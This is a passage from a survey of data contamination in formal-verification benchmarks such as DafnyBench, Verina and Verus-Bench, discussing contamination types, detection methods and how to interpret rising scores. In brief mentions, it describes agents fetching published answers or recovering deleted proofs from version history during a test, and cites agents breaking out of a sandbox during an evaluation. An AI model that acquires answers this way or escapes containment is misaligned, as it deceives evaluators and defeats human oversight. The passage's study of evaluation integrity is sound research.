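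The table would look different for other tasks. In DafnyBench, the model receives the code and restores the invariants, so remembering a Python solution adds almost nothing. If the task is to write the specification, remembering the Dafny specification gives the whole answer. Memory would help most where the description is ambiguous. The description of this exercise doesn't mention capital letters, but the specification counts them. A model that had never seen the specification might reasonably count only lowercase z, and a grader that required equivalence with the reference would mark it wrong.

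A Python solution can occasionally help with the proof too. For this exercise, it might be as short as `'z' in word.lower()`. Dafny has a similar `in` operator, so a model that reused the idea could replace the loop with `found := 'z' in w || 'Z' in w`. Dafny would probably verify that version without any invariants.

`ContainsZ` is so easy that a correct proof doesn't show whether a model remembered it or worked it out. The second invariant is the postcondition with `|w|` replaced by `i`, so a model can write it without having seen the program. With a long proof, even a partial memory could help a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half as many of the hardest VeruSAGE-Bench tasks when the task files left out the developers' lemma statements. A model that remembered those statements from training could use them much as if they were in the files.

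### Fine-tuning, worked examples and lookups

Developers often train a model further on verified programs, which may come from the same collection as the test. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew some of SAFE's training material from MBPP and tested the model on other MBPP exercises. *SpecRL* describes a later system, VeRuSyn, that scales up SAFE's method to 6.9 million verified Rust programs. In a set that large, some programs could easily solve a reworded version of a test problem.

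Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, study "semantic duplicates", which are training items that have the same content as a test item but different wording. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP's test set in the training text of Olmo, a family of open language models. When they fine-tuned models on duplicates of some items from a benchmark, accuracy on other items from it rose by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments, and by 10 to 11 points with a realistic share of duplicates. Texts that were merely similar to the test items produced no such gain.

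Removing the test exercises from a training set may therefore not be enough if the set still contains others from the same collection. But the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. It is unclear which finding applies to a Dafny or Lean version of MBPP, which has the same exercises but requires a different kind of answer.

Prompts can also contain problems closely related to the test task. When Misu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a method that finds the longest run of capital letters, the prompt included `ContainsZ` and four other verified programs. With prompts like this, GPT-4 produced verified methods with strong postconditions for 103 of the 178 test problems, compared with 34 when it saw only a one-sentence description. The longer prompt also guided the model through the steps of writing a specification, so the gain was not due to the examples alone.

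Misu and colleagues chose the examples openly and kept the test problems out of them, so this was not contamination. It would have been contamination if an example had solved the test problem itself. That may have happened in AlphaVerus, which drew its examples from a collection that includes the Dafny versions of its MBPP test tasks.

An agent can also find an answer during the test. Misu and colleagues published their programs on GitHub, so an agent with web access could download `ContainsZ`. An agent working inside a project's repository might recover a deleted proof from the version history.

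### Five types of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which precautions fail to stop it. The examples in this table apply those types to the Dafny version of `ContainsZ`.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Does a private test set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, in any form | The verified Dafny program, or a translation of it | Yes |
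| Derivative | The material behind the task | The MBPP exercise and its Python solution | No |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known after someone wrote the task | None, because the answer was known from the start | No |
| Distributional | A pattern that many such tasks share | Other verified loops that search a sequence | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The program on GitHub | Not by itself |

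Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. They count translations and paraphrases of a task's formal text as direct contamination, along with the text itself.

When the same program exists in two languages, the type of contamination depends on which version is the test. Verina has Lean versions of 49 of the 50 hand-written Dafny programs, probably including `ContainsZ`. If a model trains on the Lean version and is tested on the Dafny one, the contamination is direct, because nobody could have made the translation if the Dafny program had stayed private. If it trains on the Dafny version and is tested on the Lean one, the contamination is derivative, because the Dafny program was public before Verina existed. Even a completely private Lean benchmark, if written from MBPP, could still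 test models on exercises they have already trained on.

Angulo and colleagues also tie contamination to the ability a score is supposed to demonstrate, so earlier exposure is a problem when it lets the model succeed without that ability. This matters for proofs because human experts reuse invariants and lemmas all the time. Training on thousands of similar loops is ordinary learning if the claim is that a model can verify routine loops, but it makes the same score much weaker evidence that the model can find invariants for unfamiliar algorithms.

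Acquired contamination depends on the conditions of each test run, so benchmark builders cannot rule it out in advance. Cutting off the network is the main precaution, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### When no Dafny versions of MBPP existed

Misu and colleagues thought the models they tested had probably seen MBPP's problems and Python solutions. They argued that their Dafny dataset should not add to this leakage, because nobody had yet written Dafny versions of the problems. This claim is modest because it compares the Dafny test with the Python one rather than with a test on unseen problems.

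The premise was plausible in 2023. Little Dafny code was public, and Dafny 4.0.0, the version they used, had come out so recently that neither GPT-4 nor PaLM-2 was likely to have been trained on it. Even with a Python solution, translating and verifying it by hand took hours.

The models' results are weaker evidence that the Python solutions gave little help. In a pilot study on the 50 hand-translated exercises, GPT-4 produced verified methods for 16 and PaLM-2 for seven, while LLaMA and Code Llama wrote no syntactically correct methods with specifications. In the main test with the one-sentence prompt, 65 of the 73 methods that Dafny rejected had syntax or type errors. Even perfect recall of the algorithm would not have prevented these errors, so any advantage it gave could have gone unnoticed.

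The condition no longer held once Misu and colleagues published all 153 programs with their prompts and the models' answers. Other researchers then copied or translated many of these programs for DafnyBench, Verus-Bench and Verina. A model trained on public code from 2024 or later may have seen verified versions of an MBPP exercise in several languages. The 2023 argument therefore holds for the GPT-4 and PaLM-2 results but not for a newer model's score on the same tasks.

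### What a low proof score can show

Ye and colleagues searched a large public code collection for Verina's Lean solutions and found no overlap. They also argue that knowing the underlying algorithms does not help with verification. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of Verina's tasks but proved only 4.9% of the reference programs correct in a single attempt. They see this gap as "effectively eliminating indirect contamination risks".

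The gap shows that knowing an algorithm is not enough to prove a program correct in Lean, but the knowledge may still help. Suppose o3 would have proved only 2% of the programs if all the algorithms had been new to it. Familiarity would then have more than doubled its score, even though the score was still low.

A low score limits how large the effect of contamination can be. If a model proves 4.9% of the programs, contamination can account for at most 4.9 percentage points. In that sense, the argument was reasonable for the general-purpose models that Ye and colleagues tested, but the limit rises with the score. Goedel Prover V2, a model specialised in Lean proofs, reached 11.2% in one attempt, and the highest rate after 64 rounds of correction was 20.1%. By 2026, GPT-5.4 was solving 95% of one set of Lean vericoding tasks, a score so high that the argument can no longer rule out a large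 effect.

Low proof scores can also hide an advantage in writing code and specifications that comes from having seen the exercises before. In Verina's end-to-end task, the model writes the code, the specification and the proof. The best model got both the code and the specification right for 41.2% of the tasks, but no model completed more than 3.2% with a proof. Familiarity with the exercises could have raised the first figure substantially without much effect on the second. As models get better at proofs, any such advantage will show up in the end-to-end scores.

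The argument also considers only the algorithms, although 108 of Verina's 189 tasks came from Dafny programs that were already public with their specifications and proofs. Ye and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that findings from Verina also apply to Dafny and Verus, because all three require the same understanding of specifications and of properties such as loop invariants. If so, a model that has seen a Dafny proof should have an advantage with its Lean counterpart, which makes it less reassuring that the Lean text is new.

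A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty, which Verina does not do. Models did better on its tasks from the older Dafny collections, but those tasks may simply be easier. Verina is more cautious in its limitations section, which acknowledges that taking topics from widely used sources creates a risk of contamination.

### Proof obligations that nobody had proved

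One of the verification conditions Dafny generates for `ContainsZ` is roughly that if `found` is true exactly when there is a z before position `i`, and the letter at `i` is not a z, then `found` is true exactly when there is a z before position `i + 1`. The formula does not appear in the program, although anyone who knows the invariant can work it out.

*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests models directly on such formulas. Half of its 600 tasks come from a public gallery of programs verified with Why3, and half from C projects such as parts of the Linux kernel. Hand-written rules translate the formulas into the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

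The original projects had all passed verification, so many of their formulas were too easy for existing tools. Before generating the formulas, Xu and colleagues made them harder by deleting assertions, lemmas and instructions to apply a lemma. On Why3's own examples, these deletions reduced the success rate of Why3's strongest automatic mode from about 99% to about 62%.

They consider the risk of meaningful contamination extremely low, although the source programs, properties and annotations are all public. They give three reasons:

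- Verifiers normally generate these formulas, use them and discard them, so the formulas rarely appear online.
- After the deletions, existing automatic provers fail on most of the formulas, so no proofs of them have ever existed.
- Why3 records which prover succeeded and reruns it when necessary. It does not store the detailed proof, so the original projects have no such proofs to leak.

These are good reasons to think that models have not seen the formulas with complete proofs. The second reason does not cover the whole benchmark, because automatic provers can already prove 22% of the 600 formulas. More importantly, none of the three applies to the deleted assertions and lemmas, which remain public in the source projects and state the intermediate facts that made the proofs easy. A model that remembered one could state and prove it in its own Lean proof, then use it. The drop from 99% to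 62% shows how much this deleted text helped the automatic provers, and it could help a language model too.

So far, contamination can have added at most about two percentage points to single-attempt scores, because the best was 2.08%. Many attempts failed for basic reasons. For instance, more than 24% of the Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors.

Later models may train on formulas closely related to the test tasks. Xu and colleagues took test tasks from 100 of the gallery's 224 projects and left the other 124 for possible use in training. They did not divide the eight C projects this way, and all of them supply test tasks. One linked-list library accounts for 78 of those tasks. Training on other formulas from that library would expose a model to the same data structure and often to the same invariants.

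*Large Lemma Miners* (2025) makes a similar argument about hardware but concedes more. It tests whether models can find the extra lemmas needed to prove properties of hardware designs by induction. Some of the designs had been public for a long time, but the paper reports no published lemmas for them. Other examples began as C programs, and the paper allows that models may have seen loop invariants for these and transferred that knowledge. It still argues against dismissing the results as memorisation. That is fair, because turning a C invariant into a hardware lemma takes some reasoning, though it is easier than finding the lemma from scratch.

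### Comparing programs for familiar problems

The problems in Yu and Martins's Why3 benchmark come from LeetCode, which is public, so the models may have seen the descriptions, the standard algorithms or Python solutions. Yu and Martins's own system generated the specifications, Why3 programs and proofs. They claim only to compare different programs for the same task, and do not claim that the benchmark is free of contamination or that its problems are new to the models.

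Familiarity does not bias this comparison if it helps every kind of program equally, but it may not. Published Python solutions to LeetCode problems probably use loops over arrays more often than recursion over lists, so models may know that form best. The results point the other way:

| | Programs with loops | Recursive programs |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays | 35 of 73 verified | 44 of 73 verified |
| Lists | 35 of 73 verified | 40 of 73 verified |

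If models were more familiar with the loops, recursion may have a larger advantage than these figures suggest. Yu and Martins attribute the difference to the form of the specifications, many of which use recursive definitions. A recursive program can follow such a definition step by step, whereas a loop needs an invariant that summarises everything processed so far.

The comparison does not protect the overall success rate in the same way, because that rate might be lower on problems the models had never seen.

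### DafnyBench's warning about its sources

Loughridge and colleagues warn that contamination could be a significant limitation of DafnyBench. Most of its programs come from GitHub and may have been in existing models' training data, which could make some models look more capable than they are. If some models saw more of these programs than others, contamination can change their ranking as well as their scores.

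DafnyBench asks that tested models not be trained on the repositories it lists. This request covers the 556 scraped files but not the 226 programs from MBPP and CloverBench, which are also public. A model could be trained on both of those collections without violating the request and still have seen more than a quarter of the benchmark.

Leaving out the original repositories does not remove copies elsewhere. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A model can also pick up benchmark content by training on the output of another model that has seen it. Bursuc and colleagues have already translated DafnyBench's specifications into Verus and Lean, and AlphaVerus translated whole programs from it, with their proofs, into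 Verus. A developer could therefore exclude every repository on the list and still train on translated versions.

Loughridge and colleagues also published all the files from their GitHub search and suggest that researchers could train on those outside the benchmark. They give no strong guarantee that these files differ from the test programs. Some of the unused files failed to verify and could be older or unfinished versions of test programs.

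Researchers who train their own models can search their data for such overlaps, but outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's training data. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators report contamination status with each score and accept "unknown" as a valid entry. For a commercial model's score on DafnyBench, "unknown" is usually the only accurate entry.

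## How contamination is tested for and limited

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test tasks. Few people outside the companies that make commercial models have that data, so researchers also look for signs of memorization in the models' output. Benchmark builders can reduce the risk of contamination by writing new problems or keeping their tests private, and teams that train their own models can keep training and test tasks separate. Many of these methods come from ordinary programming or hardware design, and some work less well when the answer is a proof.

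### Searching for shared text

The simplest search is for identical runs of text. Ye and colleagues searched The Stack, a public collection of about 550 million code files from GitHub, for any run of ten tokens (the short units of text a language model reads) that also appears in Verina's Lean solutions. They found no match and concluded that there was no risk of direct contamination.

That conclusion is too strong, given the dates. The Stack dates from 2022, and Verina came out in May 2025. Ye and colleagues produced 59 of the solutions with o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, and translated another 49 from Dafny programs that Misu and colleagues published in 2024. A collection from 2022 could not contain those 108 solutions. The search is more informative about the other 81, which came from students. It suggests that the students did not copy Lean code that was on GitHub by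 2022, at least not word for word.

Dates are also better evidence than the search that contamination did not affect the original results. Every commercial model in the Verina paper dates from May 2025 or earlier, so probably none was trained on the published benchmark. This argument does not apply to newer models, whose developers could have collected Verina along with other public code.

Matching runs of tokens also misses copies with renamed variables, and a Lean solution shares almost no ten-token run with the Dafny program it was translated from. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared programs in Verilog, a language for designing chips, by their syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together. Many solutions in two Verilog benchmarks closely resembled designs in two public training sets. The same method could find a copy of a Dafny program with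 renamed variables, but not its translation into Lean.

### Matching tasks by meaning

Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, compare what tasks ask for instead of how their solutions look. Their tool works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every task description in one format, with the aim, inputs, outputs and constraints.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector. Pairs with a similarity of 0.6 or less count as unrelated, and pairs at 0.9 or more count as identical.
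3. For the pairs in between, a language model chooses one of four labels.
4. A language model removes pairs that involve a trivial task, such as adding up a list.

Suppose the test task is to return the largest element of a list. A training task that asks for the largest number in an array is "functionally identical", and one that asks for the maximum and its position is "nearly identical". Tasks with different aims but the same method have "shared logic", and the rest are "unrelated".

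Di and colleagues tested the tool on 540 pairs of tasks they had labelled by hand. Each pair had one task from MBPP, HumanEval or LiveCodeBench and one from a public fine-tuning set. To compare the tool with older methods, they counted the first three labels as contamination. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were related, recall is the share of related pairs the method found, and F1 combines the two.

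| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Comparing text and program similarity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Asking a language model for a yes-or-no verdict | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Di and colleagues sampled the 540 pairs only from those that an embedding model had already rated as similar. About half of the pairs overlapped in some way, but because of how they were sampled, that share is not a contamination rate.

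The method in the second row is adapted from one that Martin Riddell and colleagues used in 2024 to measure how much popular coding benchmarks, including MBPP, overlapped with public training data. If their original method missed reworded tasks as often as this version did, the early counts were too low. Spiesberger and colleagues later searched by meaning and found a duplicate of every MBPP test problem in the training text of the Olmo models. For a verification suite built on MBPP, the safest assumption is that a recent model has been trained on the exercises in some form.

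TRACER would need changes to work on verification tasks. Its last step removed 18.6% of the flagged pairs because they involved basic operations common in tutorials. That is reasonable for ordinary code, but an easy program can have a much harder proof. The MBPP exercise that counts the digits in a string needed three invariants and two assertions in Verus, so a training set containing that proof would reveal much of the solution. TRACER also uses task descriptions, which some DafnyBench files lack, so it would have to compare specifications for those files.

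The cost is modest for a team that has its own training data. Di and colleagues spent about $129 on GPT-5 to sort 171,654 candidate pairs, compared with $1,636 when they skipped the embedding step and sent every pair to the language model. About half of the 59 mistakes they examined came from not detecting that two tasks used the same algorithm.

### Signs of memory in a model's answers

When the training data is secret, researchers can test for contamination by looking at how confidently and consistently a model writes. Wang and colleagues applied two such tests to RTLLM and VerilogEval, two benchmarks in which models write Verilog.

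The first, Min-K% Prob, uses the probability that a model gives each token after reading the tokens before it. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities. The test takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where the sum covers only those n tokens. Wang and colleagues set K to 20, so in a ten-token line the test would use the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the average logarithm is about −0.8. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, it is about −4.3. A score closer to zero counts as evidence that the text was in the training data.

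The other test, CDD, needs only the model's answers. Wang and colleagues asked for 50 answers to each problem and measured how many tokens must change to turn one answer into another. CDD classifies a problem as memorised if enough of the answers are nearly identical, which at their main setting means differing by no more than about 5% of the tokens.

| Model | RTLLM problems flagged by CDD | RTLLM problems flagged by Min-K% Prob | RTLLM problems solved |
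|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 58% | 8% | 42% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78% | 10% | 26% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22% | 84% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 | 24% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The table does not firmly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination is severe in the commercial models and explains their better scores. The two tests, Min-K% Prob and CDD, agree on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but disagree sharply on most of the other models. Min-K% Prob also flags 84% of the problems for LLaMA 2, which solved none of them, and CDD flags every problem for GPT-4o, which solved fewer than half.

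A capable model may also give consistent answers because it knows how to solve the problem. Even when it required identical answers, CDD flagged nearly every problem for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3.1, but only about 20% for the 8-billion version. Larger models memorise more text but are also better at writing Verilog. Running the tests on newly written problems would have shown how often each gives a false positive, but Wang and colleagues did not do this. They also seem to have applied Min-K% Prob to the models' own answers rather than to the reference solutions, in which case it measured confidence more than memorisation.

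CDD would raise even more false alarms on DafnyBench, because the model returns the whole program and copies most of it from the prompt. The annotations it has to restore make up only about 14% of the average program, so two answers could differ in a third of their annotation text and still differ in less than 5% of the program. Comparing only the annotations would help, but any competent model would write an invariant such as `0 <= i <= a.Length` almost every time.

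These tests might be more useful for long Lean proofs, because a theorem can have many different proofs. If a model kept producing the same unusual helper lemma, skill alone would be a less convincing explanation. A researcher would still need scores for comparable new theorems to know how much repetition is normal.

Wang and colleagues also tried to correct for contamination with TED, a method that discards duplicate answers and those closest to the model's most typical answer. To test it, they fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on two training sets that overlapped with the benchmarks. The pass rate fell as TED discarded more answers. TED could have been removing either memorised answers or answers the model had worked out and gave consistently. A correction like this could penalise a model for solving routine proofs reliably.

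### Asking a model to restore hidden text

Another test is to hide part of a benchmark and ask the model to fill it in. In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 95 hardware tasks in which agents build software that tests a chip design. The designs came from public GitHub repositories, but experts wrote new specifications for them. For each of 60 tasks, Qian and colleagues hid two passages of the specification and asked four models for their best guess at each. A guess counted only if it matched the original exactly, apart from spaces at either end.

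GPT-6.1 Sol restored six of the 120 passages (5.0%), GPT-6 Astra four (3.3%), Claude Opus 5.5 three (2.5%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash none. Qian and colleagues take this as support for a low risk of contamination. The results are good evidence that the models could not recite the specifications. But a model that remembered the content and changed one word would get no credit, and some of the 13 successes may have been easy to guess from the surrounding text. The test also covered only the newly written part of the benchmark, so it did not test whether the models knew the public chip designs.

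This method needs care with verified programs, because a model can restore hidden invariants by reasoning, as the DafnyBench task asks it to do. The hidden text has to be something that the rest of the program does not determine. For example, the method `UpdateElements` in CloverBench sets one element of an array to 516. If a researcher hid that number everywhere in the file and a model restored it, memory would be by far the most likely explanation. Researchers could also hide comments or unusual variable names. A failure to restore such details would be much weaker evidence that the model had not seen the program, because it may have learned the proof without remembering them.

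### Changing tasks that a model may know

A researcher can also compare a model's score on the original tasks with its score on altered versions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an example from school mathematics, in which models such as Mistral scored up to 13% lower on a new, unpublished set of problems modelled on the benchmark GSM8K. The new set has to be as hard as the old one, or the lower scores could be due to harder problems.

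Verified programs are well suited to this kind of test because the verifier can confirm that an altered reference program still meets its altered specification. A script could rename every variable in a DafnyBench program, or a person could turn a method that finds the smallest element into one that finds the largest. Small edits sometimes make a solver fail to prove a true statement, so researchers should drop any altered task whose reference proof no longer passes.

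A large drop in score after the names in an exercise are changed would suggest that the model relied on the original wording. A steady score would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on a verified version of the exercise could easily adapt its invariants to the new names. Renaming therefore tests only for the most superficial memorization. Changing the task from finding the smallest value to finding the largest is a slightly stronger test, but the proof keeps the same structure.

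### Keeping training and test tasks apart

Teams that train their own models can check for overlap directly or remove the shared tasks. For example, *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, the 2026 paper on VeruSyn, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 289 tasks from three of the eight systems in VeruSAGE-Bench and used its successful attempts to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. It then removed all 289 tasks from the test, leaving 560.

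Removing whole systems is stricter than setting aside tasks at random, because functions in the same system share definitions and lemmas, so training on some would help with the others. But it removed a third of the benchmark, and scores on the remaining 560 tasks can't be compared with scores on all 849. The trained model solved 39% of the 560 tasks within 100 attempts, compared with 10% before training. The removal only prevents overlap with the training data the team added, and the base model may already have seen public code from the remaining systems.

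The separation is less clear for the smaller benchmarks in the same paper. To create more training data, Verus experts wrote nearly 1,000 example programs based on the Verus tutorial, and a model generated thousands of variations on each. Verus-Bench, one of the test sets, includes 23 tasks from Verus's tutorials and libraries. The team removed duplicates among the generated programs, but the main text does not describe checking them for overlap with Verus-Bench, MBPP or HumanEval.

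#### SAFE and the MBPP training split

Chen and colleagues relied on MBPP's official splits to keep SAFE's training and test exercises apart, but this does not appear to have worked. MBPP's documentation assigns exercises 601 to 974 to training, and the digit counter in Verus-Bench is exercise 764. SAFE's test set appears to contain the same 78 MBPP tasks as Verus-Bench, so it probably includes this one. Other test exercises are likely to come from the training split too, because Misu and colleagues sampled the tasks at random without regard to the splits.

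SAFE translated its source programs into Rust, generated specifications and proofs for them, and trained on the versions that Verus accepted. A verified Rust version of a test exercise may therefore have leaked into the training data, not just the Python solution, although its specification and proof would have differed from those in the test. The best SAFE model solved only 24 of the 78 MBPP tasks at its first attempt, so a few such cases could have affected its score noticeably.

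Chen and colleagues also set aside a random subset of CodeNet programs for testing. CodeNet contains many people's solutions to the same problems, and the team does not mention keeping all the solutions to a problem in the same set. If they did not, the training set could include other solutions to the test problems.

#### What the scores suggest about AlphaVerus

The VeruSyn experiments offer some indirect evidence on whether AlphaVerus gained from the overlap between its examples and its MBPP test tasks. The team trained the same Qwen model separately on data from AlphaVerus, SAFE and VeruSyn, and tested each version on Verus tasks from MBPP and HumanEval. The table shows the share of tasks each version solved within 100 attempts, without feedback from error messages.

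| Model | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder without extra training | 4% | 10% |
| Trained on AlphaVerus's data | 33% | 14% |
| Trained on SAFE's data | 62% | 19% |
| Trained on VeruSyn's data | 69% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for comparison | 71% | 43% |

The training sets from SAFE, VeruSyn and AlphaVerus all have some connection to MBPP. SAFE used MBPP's training split, and VeruSyn started with a model trained on SAFE's data. None of the three has a known connection to HumanEval, and all three raised the MBPP score far more than the HumanEval score. AlphaVerus's data multiplied the MBPP score by about eight but raised the HumanEval score by less than 50%. Overlap between the training data and MBPP's test problems could produce this pattern.

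Contamination is not the only explanation. Sonnet also did better on the MBPP tasks, so they may be easier once a model knows Verus. The training programs may also resemble the MBPP tasks in style without containing the same exercises. AlphaVerus's own experiments, which used its examples in prompts instead of for training, showed at least as large a proportional gain on HumanEval. Removing every MBPP exercise from the three training sets and retraining the model would give a much clearer answer.

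#### Different sources can still overlap

*ATLAS* takes its training problems from TACO, a collection of programming-contest problems, and tests on DafnyBench and on the MBPP exercises that Misu and colleagues prepared. The ATLAS team generated 2,751 verified Dafny programs from TACO and turned them into about 19,000 training examples. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on DafnyBench from 32.4% to 56.9% and roughly quadrupled its score on the MBPP exercises.

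This is a better separation than in dafny-annotator, an earlier project that trained on one part of DafnyBench and tested on the rest. But different sources can contain the same problem. For example, one training program printed by the ATLAS team checks whether a string is a palindrome, a standard exercise that could easily also appear in the coursework on GitHub. The paper reports no search for such cases. Comparing all 2,751 programs with the 178 MBPP test problems would involve about 490,000 pairs, few enough for a tool like TRACER to check with modest resources.

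### New problems and private tests

Builders can avoid much of this work by using problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this for ordinary code by regularly collecting new contest problems. For a verification benchmark, the relevant date is when the original problem was published, so an MBPP exercise with a new Dafny specification still counts as an old problem.

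Replacing benchmark tasks to limit contamination takes continual work. Each CLEVER specification took an average of 40 minutes to write and review, so 100 new tasks would take about 67 hours, not counting reference proofs. At the pace of Misu and colleagues' hand translations, 100 complete Dafny programs would take over 400 hours. Models now reduce this work, but people still have to check the specifications. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that changing a benchmark's tasks makes it harder to measure progress over time. Keeping some old tasks alongside the new ones would help, but would give the old tasks time to leak.

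Writing new specifications for existing material makes it less likely that a model has seen their wording in training, but the model may still have seen the underlying designs or algorithms. Qian and colleagues needed 19 experts over three months to build DVBench, including its test plans and reference solutions, but the chip designs behind the new specifications were already public. AlgoVeri has the same limitation because its hand-written specifications are for textbook algorithms.

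A private test set keeps the tasks themselves out of training data unless someone leaks them. It also prevents other researchers from checking the results, and Al-Lawati and colleagues raise this objection for benchmarks in general. The objection is stronger in verification, where published specifications have often turned out to be wrong. Sosso and colleagues could find faults in 80 of CLEVER's 161 specifications only because the benchmark was public. The owner of a private test set would have to pay for similar audits, or others would have to trust specifications they could not read.

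Atmosphere, one of the systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, was still private when Yang and colleagues began testing models on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent, solved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks, which it could not have done by recalling the published proofs unless the code had leaked. In the later VeruSyn tests, where Sonnet could not run Verus itself, it solved 24% of the Atmosphere tasks within 100 attempts, compared with about 55% of the tasks from the other systems. Familiarity with the public systems may explain part of that gap, but Atmosphere's tasks could also be harder.

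Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a compromise between public and private tests. The builder would publish the internal values that a particular language model computes while reading a question, instead of the question's text. That model can use the values to produce an answer, but ordinary training requires the original tokens. Other models would need the values translated into their own internal format, and the paper suggests adapting existing techniques to do this.

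The proposal fits verification poorly. The verifier needs the specification in plain text to grade an answer, so somebody would have to keep a readable copy and run the checks for everyone. In an annotation task, the model also has to return the whole program, so a correct answer would reveal the hidden text.

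## What the rise in success rates shows

Success rates on DafnyBench rose from 68% in 2024 to 93% in 2026. Models improved a great deal in that time, but the benchmark's answers were public throughout, and researchers also changed how they ran the tests.

### DafnyBench scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | System | Programs verified | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | Up to ten attempts |
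| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | Prompts from 2024 |
| September 2025 | Union of seven models | 96.8% | Prompts from 2024 |
| January 2026 | DafnyPro | 86.2% | Library of proof hints |
| June 2026 | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | Up to 20 rounds, with notes and a reviewer |

Bursuc and colleagues describe the rise from 68% to 96% as progress in language models. Only about 21 points of that rise come from the difference between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest comes from pooling.

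*AxDafny* reports an improvement of 6.5 points over DafnyPro's 86.2%, which it treats as the best earlier result. Its comparison leaves out the 89.2% for Opus 4.1, and the improvement over that result is only 3.5 points.

### Five possible explanations

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Models became better at proofs | Gains on new and private programs as well as public ones |
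| Models saw the public answers | Larger gains where proofs are public, even on the first attempt |
| Researchers used better prompts and tools | The same model scores higher in the new set-up |
| Someone repaired broken tasks | Gains only on the 70 broken programs, or at most nine points |
| Researchers pooled several models | A union that beats every model in it |

Pooling doesn't affect the comparison between the two Claude models. Prompts and repairs probably explain little of the difference between them either, because Bursuc and colleagues used the original programs and prompts.

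Prompts and tools matter much more in the 2026 results. DafnyPro verified only 76.2% of the programs without its library of hints, ten points less than with it. Banerjee and colleagues show how they used a model to generate hints, with the example of a method that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Dafny could not verify the first attempt. The verified reference contains an assertion that the first attempt lacks:

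```dafny
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

This hint states that the part of the array up to its end is the whole array. Dafny can then prove that a fact about the part the loop has read holds for the whole array once the loop finishes. Many loops need the same hint, so it is a general technique. But if the library drew on reference solutions to the benchmark's own programs, some of the ten-point rise came from exposure to the answers.

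The main possible explanations for the rise between the two Claude models are therefore greater ability and greater exposure to the benchmark. First attempts offer some evidence about which matters more, because a model that has memorized a whole proof shouldn't need error messages to reproduce it. On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 verified only about 38% of the DafnyBench programs that need annotations, so it could not reproduce most of the answers from memory. It may still have memorized parts of them, or memorized whole proofs and reproduced them with small mistakes.

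The scores of Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 also make memorization less likely as the main cause of the rise. Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by 17 points on DafnyBench, although GPT-5 attempted only 768 of the 782 programs. Bursuc and colleagues turned many of those programs into vericoding tasks, where a model that remembered the original program would already have both the code and the proof. Opus 4.1 led by only three points on these tasks, 67.0% to 63.9%. If it had led on DafnyBench because it remembered more of the programs, it should have led by more on the vericoding tasks too. Some of the 17 points may instead reflect how well each model handles being asked to return the whole program.

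Newer models have also had more Dafny code to learn from. Loughridge and colleagues downloaded about 15,000 Dafny files on GitHub by the end of 2023, while a GitHub search reported in *AxDafny* returned about 120,000 in June 2026. The two counts used different methods, so the true increase may not be eightfold. More code would help a model learn Dafny, but the new files probably include copies of DafnyBench and translations of its programs.

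### How much exposure could explain

A simple formula shows how far exposure could distort a score. Let c be the share of tasks whose answers the model has seen. Then:

observed rate = (1 − c) × clean rate + c × exposed rate

The clean rate is the success rate on tasks the model has not seen, and the exposed rate is its success rate on the others. Solving for the clean rate gives:

clean rate = (observed rate − c × exposed rate) / (1 − c)

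Contamination inflates a score most if the model solved every exposed task. For example, 164 of DafnyBench's 782 programs, or 21%, come from MBPP. If Opus 4.1 had seen and solved all of them, its success rate on the other programs would be (0.892 − 0.21) / 0.79, or about 86%. Exposure to the MBPP programs alone would therefore have raised its overall score at most about three points above its rate on the rest of the benchmark.

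The limit becomes much weaker if the model has also seen the programs from GitHub:

| Programs exposed and solved | Share of DafnyBench | Clean rate implied by a score of 89.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89% |
| All from MBPP | 21% | 86% |
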